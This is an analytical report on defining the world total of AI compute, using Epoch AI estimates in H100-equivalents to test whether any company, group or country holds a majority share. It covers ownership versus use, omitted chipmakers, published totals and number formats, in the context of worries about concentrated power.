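# Defining the World Total of AI Compute for a Majority-Share Threshold

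## Compute shares, the chips behind them and a reference count

AI compute is the capacity of chips to do the arithmetic that artificial intelligence models need, measured in operations per second. Most of the supply is in data centers, on chips that a few firms designed for this work, and a similarly small number of companies own most of it. Developers need compute both to create a model and to run it for users, so people who worry about concentrated power track how the supply is divided among companies and countries. Some treat control of more than half of it as a sign of danger.

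Whether anyone has crossed the majority threshold depends on how the world total is counted. Counts differ on whether they include gaming cards, chips that companies design for themselves, chips not yet installed, and chips from several generations ago. These choices can put an actor near the threshold above or below it.

### What the chips do and who has them

A neural network, the type of program behind today's AI models, consists mostly of large grids of numbers called weights. To produce an output, the computer multiplies those grids by others that encode the input. Each entry in the result is a sum of products that does not depend on the other entries, so a chip can compute thousands of them at once. An ordinary processor uses much of its area to run varied instructions quickly, one after another, while an AI accelerator uses that area for units that multiply and add in parallel. Operators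 link thousands of accelerators into clusters, often called supercomputers. These clusters process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) to predict the next word and, as Fast Company Middle East points out, do not solve equations for weather forecasts. Operators use the chips for training, which produces or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished one.

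Nvidia and AMD design accelerators and sell them on the open market. Google designs its TPUs, and Amazon its Trainium chips, mainly for their own data centers. Huawei designs the Ascend series in China. According to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both Nvidia's and Google's chips and about 90 percent of all leading-edge logic chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) refers to this supply chain when it describes compute as "profoundly monopolized at key points". This kind of concentration differs from a majority share of compute, because TSMC makes most of the world's accelerators but does not decide what runs on them after delivery.

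That decision passes to whoever owns or rents the chips. The main owners are the hyperscalers, the largest data-center operators, which here means Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All of them except Meta rent part of their compute to other companies, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known developers of AI models, rent almost all of their compute from hyperscalers and other cloud companies.

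### Why a share, and why half

The fear behind the marker is about relative advantage. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes the extreme case. A project builds AGI, an AI system that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The AGI speeds up AI research until it yields superintelligence, and the project then holds a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Forethought presents this as a possibility whose likelihood depends on how fast and how long AI research accelerates, and how few actors control it. It considers a private company least likely to gain this advantage, because the company's own government can step in.

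Rose Hadshar describes a more gradual route in *Extreme power concentration*, an essay for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Large undertakings have always needed many willing people (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak), and the need to persuade them limits what a small group can do. A group with a large enough workforce of AI systems would not face that limit.

Neither argument rests on a share of compute, but linking them to one is a natural inference. AI workers run on chips, so an actor with more chips can run more workers, or run them faster, and can test more research ideas. Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. It has an interest in saying so, since it is arguing for export controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. But *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications,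 also names control over compute as the central factor concentrating power in AI.

An actor with more than half of the world's AI compute has more than everyone else combined, so its rivals cannot match it even by pooling their chips. Below half, an actor's lead depends on whether its rivals would pool theirs. An actor with 30 percent that faces ten rivals with 7 percent each has more than four times the compute of any one of them, so danger can begin well before an actor reaches half.

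Few worked-out proposals support a majority threshold, despite its intuitive appeal. Hadshar comes close to one in an invented scenario, in which a merger would create a company with "60% of compute used to train and run US AI systems" and the attempt to block it fails. Her percentage covers only compute used for American AI systems, and she gives no total for America or the world. The 60 percent would be a majority of world compute only if American AI systems used more than five-sixths of the world's supply, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 (leaving aside anything the company ran elsewhere). Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the United States 52 percent of the votes in a multinational project and have it host 50 percent of the project's own data centers. Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, which aims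 at a monopoly on AGI, but the paper doesn't set a share of the world's chips or give a world total.

Among these works, only Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares actual companies' compute with half of a stated world total. It concludes that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The total is about 20 million H100e of chips sold, of which perhaps 16 million or 12 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The paper uses half as a convenient way to describe the market and does not claim that anything dangerous happens above that share.

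Other works treat large shares as important without setting a threshold. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* treats ownership of a "meaningful share" of global compute as leverage for a continent, since foreign companies and governments would then hesitate to cut that continent off. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described control over computation as "fairly widely distributed" at the time and placed the risk with governments that might centralize authority over it. None of these works both sets the danger line at half of world compute and gives the total, though a proposal that does may exist.

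### The reference count

An actor's share s is its own compute a divided by the world total T, the denominator:

s = a / T

All calculations below use the same T, Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100e of AI accelerators sold by the end of 2025. H100-equivalents (H100e) measure a chip's computing power as a multiple of that of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

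Epoch AI assembles its sales data from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports. It tracks the five largest designers of accelerators, which are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for the other three. Epoch reasons that earlier shipments matter little because the stock grows so fast that the latest two years make up most of it. It tries to count chips that have reached the buyer and are ready to install, whether or not they are running yet, and it does not subtract chips that owners have since retired. Where Epoch gives a 90 percent confidence interval for an estimate, the upper bound is usually about twice the lower bound. The 20 million figure is therefore a useful starting point but too uncertain to quote to two decimal places.

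| Actor | Million H100e, end of 2025 | Share of 20 million | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% | owned |
| Meta | about 2.3 | 11.5% | owned |
| Five hyperscalers together | about 14.2 | 71% | owned |
| Chinese companies together | just over 1 | just over 5% | owned |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 | 8.5% | used |

No company in the table is close to half. Google, the largest owner, has 25 percent and would need twice as much compute to reach half, with the total held fixed. Whether a group has passed half depends on whether it counts as a single actor. The five hyperscalers together held 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, so the United States is well past half if compute is counted by the owner's nationality. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for the same cloud customers, so adding their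 shares together requires some reason to think they would act together. Google's share alone is still remarkable compared with the rest of the economy, where, as Hadshar notes, no company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP.

Estimates of Nvidia's share show that the choice of total matters even apart from edge cases. IAPS puts the company at 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs came to almost 4 million H100e, or a fifth of the reference count. That leaves at most 80 percent for Nvidia, before counting chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The two estimates may refer to different dates, and a market share can leave out chips that a company builds for its own use.

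### Owned and used

The last row of the table uses a different basis from the others because OpenAI owns almost none of its compute. When a developer runs its models on a cloud company's chips, Epoch AI credits those chips to the cloud company. A list of owners therefore counts the chips OpenAI uses under Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud provider CoreWeave, and the chips Anthropic uses under Amazon and Google.

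Usage is harder to estimate than ownership. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from the company's disclosure that its data centers drew up to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It converted that power into 1.7 million H100e using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and an assumed mix of generations. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16 billion by plausible hourly prices gave a broadly similar figure. Google's usage is hard to estimate because its compute is split within the company. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business, and the rest is divided between its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and internal uses such as the recommender systems that choose the content and advertisements people see. Epoch's best guess is that DeepMind accounted for slightly under half of Google's compute. It is therefore unclear whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, although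 Google as a whole owned about three times what OpenAI rented.

Every chip has one owner and, when it is working, one user at a time, so counting by use instead of ownership reassigns chips between companies without changing T. Mixing the two methods can count some chips twice. Adding the hyperscalers' 14.2 million to OpenAI's 1.7 million gives 15.9 million, or almost 80 percent, but OpenAI rents most of its 1.7 million from the hyperscalers, whose 14.2 million already includes it. The true combined share exceeds 71 percent only by what OpenAI rents from companies like CoreWeave.

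The numerator and denominator must also count chips at the same stage, either sold or installed. OpenAI's 1.7 million is compute in working data centers, while the 20 million sold includes chips that buyers had not yet installed. Against Epoch's estimates of installed compute, 16 million or 12 million, OpenAI's share is 11 or 14 percent instead of 8.5. Mixing the stages can also make Google appear close to a majority, because its 5 million chips sold are 42 percent of 12 million installed. On matching bases, Google had 5 million of 20 million sold, or about 4 million of 16 million installed, and both are 25 percent.

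Even on a consistent basis, reasonable people will assign some compute differently. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud service for its own customers. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips. Epoch estimates that including this compute would raise OpenAI's total by around 25 percent, with 50 percent as an upper bound, which would take it from 8.5 percent of the reference count to between 10.6 and 12.8 percent. Ownership can also be unclear, since outside investors hold part of some data centers that Epoch attributes to xAI. Rental deals can quickly make the list by user differ from the list by owner. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic, a deal that moves 1.5 percent of the reference count from one user to another without changing the owner.

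There is a case for counting compute by either user or owner when a majority share is meant to mark dangerous control. The user decides what the chips compute today, while the owner decides who may use them when the contract runs out, and perhaps sooner in a crisis. Whichever basis is chosen, the numerator and the total must both use it.

Shares may also change fastest when compute is counted by who uses it. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration it calls naïve, the two companies start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their joint share would then grow by a third each year and pass half after a little over three years (0.2 × (4/3)^3.2 ≈ 0.5). Epoch doubts that chip production could sustain such growth for long without dramatic economic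 change.

### What happens when the total changes

Most disputes about the denominator come down to whether some category of chips belongs in it. Let the category have size c, measured as a fraction of the present total T, and let the actor hold a fraction f of it. If the category goes in, the actor's compute rises from sT to sT + fcT and the total rises from T to T + cT. Dividing one by the other, T cancels:

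s' = (s + fc) / (1 + c)

The change in share, s' − s, is c(f − s)/(1 + c). It is positive only when f exceeds s, meaning the actor holds a larger share of the new chips than of the old ones. An actor can therefore lose share even if it owns most of the chips added. For example, if the count added a category one-tenth the size of the reference count and the hyperscalers held 60 percent of it, their share would fall from 71 percent to (0.71 + 0.06)/1.1, or 70 percent. Google, at 25 percent, would fall to 22.7 percent if it held none of that category and rise to 27.3 percent if it held half.

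Taking a category out reverses the signs:

s' = (s − fc) / (1 − c)

Here the share rises only when f is smaller than s. If the total loses a tenth of its compute and none of that tenth belongs to Google, Google's share rises from 25 to 27.8 percent. In both rules, c is a fraction of the total before the change, so adding 5 million H100e to 20 million means c = 0.25, but removing the same 5 million from the resulting 25 million means c = 0.20.

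Some corrections need neither rule. Epoch's figure for Chinese companies leaves out chips smuggled in past American export controls, and Epoch cites an estimate of over 100,000 such Nvidia A100s and H100s for 2024. Nvidia presumably sold those chips to someone first, so the total already includes them under another owner. Reassigning 100,000 H100e would raise the Chinese share by half a percentage point and leave T unchanged.

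The adding rule also shows how secure a majority is. If an actor has a share s above one half and the count expands to include a category of which it owns nothing (f = 0), its share becomes s/(1 + c), which is below one half when c exceeds 2s − 1.

| Starting share | Added compute that ends the majority, as a fraction of the old total | In H100e, from 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.4 million |
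| 52% | 4% | 0.8 million |
| 55% | 10% | 2 million |
| 60% | 20% | 4 million |
| 71% | 42% | 8.4 million |

If the actor owns a fraction f of the added chips, the margin widens to (2s − 1)/(1 − 2f). An actor at 52 percent that owns a quarter of the added chips keeps its majority until the addition reaches 8 percent of the original total, or 1.6 million H100e. An actor that owns half or more of the added chips keeps its majority however large the addition is.

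The hyperscalers' joint majority would therefore survive the addition of any category smaller than two-fifths of the present count, even if they owned none of it. But a single actor at 52 percent would lose its majority if the total had omitted 0.8 million H100e belonging to others. Epoch's confidence interval for Google's TPUs alone is wider than that, running from 3.1 to 4.5 million.

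## Published world totals and what each one counts

Several published figures are used as world totals of AI compute, but they count different things. Epoch AI adds up the accelerators that chipmakers have sold. A group led by Konstantin Pilz compiled a list of AI supercomputers that covers only a fraction of the world's capacity, but its national shares can be mistaken for shares of the world total. Market researchers and governments publish totals that include ordinary servers. The five hyperscalers hold 71 percent of Epoch's total but probably less than half of the world's data-center capacity of all kinds.

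### From revenue to chips

Chipmakers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from their revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it subtracts networking equipment from reported data center revenue, which left $102.3 billion of $115.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. It deducts another 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services, then splits the remainder among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, such as its statement that the new Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion in the last quarter of that year. Epoch then divides each model's revenue by its average price to get a number of chips, which it converts into H100e.

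Prices are a weak point because Nvidia does not publish them. Epoch assumes that an H100 sold in 2024 cost between $25,000 and $32,000. The same revenue implies 22 percent fewer chips at the top of that range than at the bottom.

Epoch AI's model can be partly checked against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Epoch counts about 100,000 Blackwells at one Texas data center as 250,000 H100e. At that rate, the 0.46 million Blackwells missing from the model would equal about 1.15 million H100e. Subtracting the 0.3 million surplus Hoppers leaves a shortfall of 0.85 million H100e, or 4 percent of the reference count. The hyperscalers own about 60 percent of Nvidia's compute. If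 they owned the same percentage of the shortfall, correcting it would lower their share of the total from 71 to 70.5 percent.

Epoch uses different evidence for the other makers. AMD reports its AI chips together with ordinary server processors, so Epoch starts from the company's statement that the AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. It estimates Google's chips from payments to the company's design partner, Broadcom, and Amazon's mainly from a number Amazon disclosed. For Huawei, it weighs outside estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch mostly follows SemiAnalysis and estimates 530,000 H100e for 2025, up from 180,000 in 2024.

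### From chips to owners

Epoch AI has to estimate who bought the chips to turn sales into shares. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch divides this revenue among companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' investment spending. For 2025 it attributes 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue to Microsoft, about 13 percent to Meta, about 9 percent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 percent to Oracle.

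Large buyers pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is greater than their share of the revenue. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average price implies. With h at one half and d between 5 and 10 percent, the correction adds 3 to 6 percent to their chip counts.

Epoch credits Google and Amazon with all the chips they design, and Chinese companies with all of Huawei's. It estimates the holdings of CoreWeave (about 0.85 million H100e) and xAI (about 0.55 million) from the capacity of their data centers. About a quarter of Nvidia's compute is in a category called "Other", which includes dozens of smaller cloud companies and has no full breakdown. No single buyer in that category could be near a majority of the world total, since a quarter of Nvidia's compute is less than a quarter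 of it.

The hyperscalers' compute and the world total come largely from the same sales model, so an error in Nvidia's sales moves both in the same direction. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e is estimated from its electricity use, so an error in the total directly changes its share. If the true total were 10 percent higher, OpenAI's share would be 7.7 percent instead of 8.5.

### The makers left out

Epoch AI calculated the hyperscalers' 71 percent from the chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It has since added a sixth chip family, from the Beijing chip designer Cambricon. Epoch estimates that Cambricon sold about 25,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025, and rates each at 0.26 H100e. That comes to 35,000 H100e, less than 0.2 percent of the reference count, and including it would lower the 71 percent by about a tenth of a percentage point.

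Epoch leaves out several other makers. Meta says it has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but most are probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's power. Little is public about Microsoft's Maia chip. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but Epoch doubts that it did. The start-ups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova also sell AI chips.

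Epoch puts all the omitted makers together at "likely <10%" of the world's stock of AI computing power. If they made up exactly 10 percent, the chips Epoch tracks would be the other 90 percent, and the full total would be 20/0.9, or 22.2 million H100e. An actor that owned none of the omitted chips would keep nine-tenths of its calculated share:

0.71 × 0.9 ≈ 0.64

The hyperscalers' share would therefore be at least about 64 percent, and Google's at least 22.5 percent. The hyperscalers' share would be above that minimum, because Meta and Microsoft are among the omitted makers and presumably keep the chips they make. If the five companies owned half of the omitted compute, their share would be 69 percent.

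If the count misses 10 percent of the world total, a single actor would need a calculated share above 55.6 percent (0.5/0.9) to have a majority no matter who owned the missing chips. The 10 percent figure is a judgment based on fairly shallow research into individual companies, on supplies of the memory and packaging that AI chips need, and on Epoch's view that it would have heard of another maker as large as AMD.

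### Three published values for one count

Published values for Epoch's count differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which announced the data on January 8, 2026, gave more than 15 million H100e. It put the chips' power draw at over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the data center. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million, with Nvidia accounting for more than 60 percent, and Epoch's methodology now gives about 20 million.

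One more quarter of sales probably accounts for most of the difference between 15 and 20 million. Epoch's original Nvidia data ended in October 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart of shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025, shows 2.96 million H100e from Nvidia and 976,000 from Google. Adding AMD, Amazon and Huawei brings the quarter to 4.5 million. Revisions also affect the totals. Epoch first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, then cut this to 1.4 million after Amazon published its own number. At 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100e, that removed about 0.7 million H100e from both the total and Amazon's holdings.

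Google's 5 million H100e is 25 percent of the 20 million total, and both figures are for the end of 2025. It would be a third of 15 million or 29 percent of 17.1 million, but those comparisons aren't valid because those totals are for other dates.

### The list of AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 individual machines from 2019 to early 2025, found by searching company announcements, rankings of scientific supercomputers and records of AI training runs. To qualify, a machine had to contain AI chips, occupy a single campus and, when it began operating, have at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new cluster needed roughly 2,000 comparable chips.

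Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured 10 to 20 percent of the capacity that meets their definition, and Epoch AI's sales data support that range. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. The machines that Pilz and colleagues found in the United States (850,000 H100e), China (110,000) and the European Union (50,000) total 1.01 million H100e. That is 15 percent of 6.7 million, a little less of the larger stock that existed by March 2025, and only 5 percent of the reference count. The check is not independent, because some of the team work at Epoch AI and Pilz and colleagues also estimated their coverage from chip production.

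The list's best-known result is that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing performance and China about 15 percent. The paper's abstract limits both figures to "total performance in our dataset". Its executive summary drops that limit, giving the United States three-quarters of "total AI supercomputer performance" under a heading that says the country hosts 75 percent of AI supercomputers. A reader of the summary could easily take this to mean 75 percent of the world's AI compute. That reading ignores the dataset's 10 to 20 percent coverage and its minimum size for inclusion. The shares also describe where machines are located, and many of those machines rent out their capacity to users elsewhere.

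Pilz and colleagues consider the national shares broadly representative because they agree with other data, but shares estimated from a sample could still be wrong. China's share in the list rose to about 40 percent at the start of 2022, and they can't tell whether the rise was real. They found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and they believe they cover government machines better than corporate ones. For that reason they don't calculate shares for individual companies, so the list can't show whether a company has a majority.

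The unit also changes the shares within the list. The 75 and 15 percent refer to 16-bit operations. In H100e, China's 110,000 is at most 11 percent of the list, since the three regions alone add up to 1.01 million. A chip's H100e is its speed in its fastest low-precision format divided by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice the H100's 16-bit speed. A chip with no 8-bit mode therefore gets half as many H100e as a comparison of 16-bit speeds would give. Dividing China's 16-bit total of 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second by the H100's 8-bit speed gives 96,000, close to the published 110,000, so most of the Chinese capacity on the list probably consists of chips counted as no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit operations.

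Confusing the list of clusters with the count of chips sold can also make a company's share look too small. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Global AI Compute Is Doubling Every 7 Months* reports that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, the rate Stanford HAI gives alongside its figure of 17.1 million, and adds that the figure covers only 10 to 20 percent of the total. That percentage applies to the list of clusters. Applying it to the 20 million H100e of chips sold would imply a world total of 100 to 200 million H100e and cut Google's share from 25 percent to between 2.5 and 5 percent.

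### The same country under different totals

China's share is smaller in Epoch's data than in the list of supercomputers. Chinese companies bought about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips through official channels and about 745,000 H100e from Huawei and Cambricon. Together, these purchases are 5.7 percent of the reference count.

Smuggling could add substantially to China's total. Epoch estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China illegally in 2024 and 2025, well above the earlier estimate for 2024 alone. At the upper end, smugglers would have supplied China with more than all the legal sellers combined. Reassigning these chips to China doesn't change the world total, and it shouldn't change the hyperscalers' share, since Epoch assumes the chips came through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies.

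The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla (which reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025) together own 15.7 million H100e, which puts the United States' share by ownership at 79 percent or more. GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), a commentary from an investment firm, gives a much higher figure of 93 percent of global AI compute capacity.

| Total and basis | United States | China |
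|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips sold, by owner, legal sales only | at least 79% | 5.7% |
| The same, with smuggled chips | at least 79% | 7.2–13.7% |
| Pilz and colleagues, by location, 16-bit operations | 75% | 15% |
| The same list, in H100e | at most 84% | at most 11% |
| GSFM, "global AI compute capacity" | 93% | not given |

The 93 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch's data. With China at 5.7 percent or more, it would leave at most 1.3 percent for all other countries combined. But Nvidia attributed 15 percent of its 2025 data-center revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that build AI capacity for countries other than the United States. Nvidia supplied about 65 percent of the compute sold at the end of that year, so these projects would account for nearly a tenth of the compute sold in 2025. Counting by location would probably lower the American share further, since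 American companies also run data centers abroad.

The United States still has well over half in all of these counts, while China's share varies by more than a factor of two. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centers abroad, and counting by owner or by location would not attribute those chips to them.

### Totals that include ordinary servers

A much broader total counts all data centers, whether or not they run AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026) cites the market research firm Synergy Research Group, which attributes 48 percent of the world's data-center capacity to hyperscale operators, 32 percent to companies' own facilities and 20 percent to other providers.

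Synergy's hyperscale operators may not be the same companies as Epoch's five. If they include all five, those five hold at most 48 percent of data-center capacity, which includes the machines that store company records and run websites, compared with 71 percent of AI accelerators. Synergy expects hyperscale operators to reach 67 percent of capacity by 2031, so the five may hold a majority by both measures within a few years.

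China's official computing-power figures combine general-purpose servers and scientific supercomputers with AI chips, so dividing them by Epoch's total wouldn't give China's share. Suppose a country had 5 percent of the world's AI chips and 25 percent of the world's ordinary servers. Its share of a total that weighted the two equally would be 15 percent, which would be a poor measure of its capacity to train or run AI models.

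If the threshold is meant to track power over AI, there is little reason to include a bank's database servers in the world total. They can run small models, but a company can't combine them to replace a cluster of accelerators.

### Growth since the end of 2025

The reference count was out of date by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In November it reported that the 8-bit capacity of all chips sold had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives the period for that comparison as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026.

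At these rates, the total in mid-2026 was probably a little over 30 million H100e. Sales growth of 2.5-fold a year is about 26 percent a quarter. Sales were 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, so they would have been about 5.7 million and then 7.1 million in the next two quarters, bringing the total to nearly 33 million. Working back at the same rate puts the stock in mid-2025 at about 12 million, and multiplying that by 2.6 gives 31 million.

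Press reports can lag behind this growth. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, wrote in the summer of 2026 that there were "about 20 million AI chips" in the world's data centers "today", citing Epoch AI. That figure counts H100e sold by the end of 2025, not physical chips in use. A company with 10 million H100e in mid-2026 would appear to hold half of the world's compute on the old total, but its actual share of the 32 million total would be about 31 percent.

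Ownership data lag further behind than sales data. Epoch's series for the five hyperscalers stops at the end of 2025 because the next quarter's figures were not final. Nvidia said its other customers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026, and the hyperscalers' share of its data-center revenue fell to slightly over half. The hyperscalers' joint majority of world compute was still safe. If the world total grew from 20 to 32 million H100e by mid-2026, they would have fallen below half only by buying less than 15 percent of the additional 12 million.

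Google's share is harder to update because Google no longer buys all of its TPUs. TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. Broadcom's plans for 2026 include one gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic, which Epoch equates to roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, that is about 1.4 million H100e, which would be included in Google's total in a count by chip designer and in Anthropic's in a count by owner.

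Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives newer estimates of who uses the chips, for the same date as the reference count. Its medians for December 2025 are 1.58 million H100e for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI. With OpenAI's 1.7 million, the five used 6.1 million, or 31 percent of the chips sold. That is 51 percent of Epoch's lower estimate of 12 million installed, but each developer's figure is far too uncertain to tell whether the group used more or less than half.

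## The unit in which unlike chips are added together

AI chips differ too much in computing power to be totaled by counting them. Nvidia's B200, from its Blackwell generation, can do about 17 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. If one company owned a million B200s and another owned a million H20s, each would have half of their combined chips, but the first would have 94 percent of the computing power. It also isn't always clear what counts as one chip. Jensen Huang's slide listed Nvidia's 3 million Blackwells as 6 million because, as Epoch AI explains, he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.

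### From chips to H100e

Epoch AI starts its conversion with a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second. "Peak" is the speed with every arithmetic unit busy, and "dense" excludes the higher speeds that makers advertise for calculations in which a chip can skip zeros. Epoch divides this number by the H100's 1,979 trillion and multiplies the result by the number of chips. For Amazon's Trainium2, which peaks at 1,299 trillion operations, the calculation is:

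1,299 / 1,979 ≈ 0.66

Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips therefore come to about 0.92 million H100e, or 4.6 percent of the reference count.

When a chip uses fewer bits to store each number, it calculates faster but rounds more coarsely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8 bits because AI companies now widely run models in 8-bit formats and the major laboratories also train in them. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), also describes 8 bits as the leading format for training, though most models in 2025 still used 16. Most chips run half as fast when the number of bits doubles, so the choice rarely changes the ratio between two chips' speeds.

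Other units can change the ratio a great deal. The table shows how much each chip counts for when one H100 counts as 1. Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure used in American export rules, and memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can read from its memory each second. Power includes the chip's share of the server and other computing equipment, and prices are for 2025.

| Chip | 8-bit operations | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Power | Price |
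|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | at least 0.9 | – | 0.45 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.26 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | – | – | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | – | – | – | 0.47 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

A change of unit affects an actor's share only if its chips differ from the average. Let r_a be the amount of the new unit (watts, say, or dollars) per H100e in the actor's fleet, and r_w the same ratio for the whole world. The actor's new share is

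s' = s × r_a / r_w

An actor with 45 percent of the world's H100e would have a majority in the new unit if its chips' average amount of that unit per H100e were more than 11 percent above the world average.

### Number formats and the export-control measure

A chip's H100e rating depends on the quality of its reported specifications, as Cambricon's Siyuan 590 shows. Epoch AI rates it at 0.26 H100e, based on a press report of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Other reports give 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 35 percent of the H100's 16-bit speed. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits per operation, and the H100 scores 15,832 in either format. The Siyuan 590's TPP, however, is 4,096 when calculated from its reported 8-bit speed and 5,520 from its reported 16-bit speed, while analysts at Bernstein give 4,493. Because these figures disagree, part of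 the gap between 0.26 and 0.35 probably comes from poor data.

The gap hardly affects anyone's share. Rating all the Siyuan 590s sold by the end of 2025 at 0.35 would add about 12,000 H100e to China's total and 0.06 percentage points to its share.

The choice of format matters more for Nvidia's newer chips. A B300 can do 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, three times as many rather than twice. The H100 can't calculate in 4 bits, so its top speed is its 8-bit rate of 1,979 trillion. A B300 is therefore worth 2.5 H100s in 8-bit operations, 3.8 by TPP and 7.6 if each chip is counted at its top speed.

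IFP estimated how far the United States would lead China in compute produced in 2026 if no American chips reached China. The lead was 21-fold with Blackwell chips counted at 8 bits, which would make China's share of the two countries' combined output 4.5 percent, and 49-fold at 4 bits, which would make it 2.0 percent. An earlier IFP report that used total processing performance (TPP) found a 31-fold lead, which would make China's share 3.1 percent.

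Counting at 4 bits would also lower Google's share, because its TPUs do not support 4-bit training. Epoch AI's count of 2.54 million Blackwells consists of 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s. Counting these at their 4-bit speeds would add about 8.8 million H100e, or 0.44 of the reference count. Google probably owned about a tenth of them, so its share would fall from 25 to about 20 percent:

(0.25 + 0.1 × 0.44) / 1.44 ≈ 0.20

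A 4-bit count would exaggerate the advantage of Blackwells, at least as AI companies used them in late 2025. Industry experts told IFP that no company had yet managed to use the extra 4-bit speed in training. Older chips can also store a model's weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which gives them much of the benefit of 4-bit formats when they run models. TPP has a similar weakness because it treats speeds in different formats as interchangeable. The 8-bit count is the better default until developers use 4-bit arithmetic widely.

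### Memory bandwidth and the H20

To write each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth therefore often predicts how many users a chip can serve better than operations per second does. Epoch AI considers H100e most accurate for training, which usually depends more on arithmetic.

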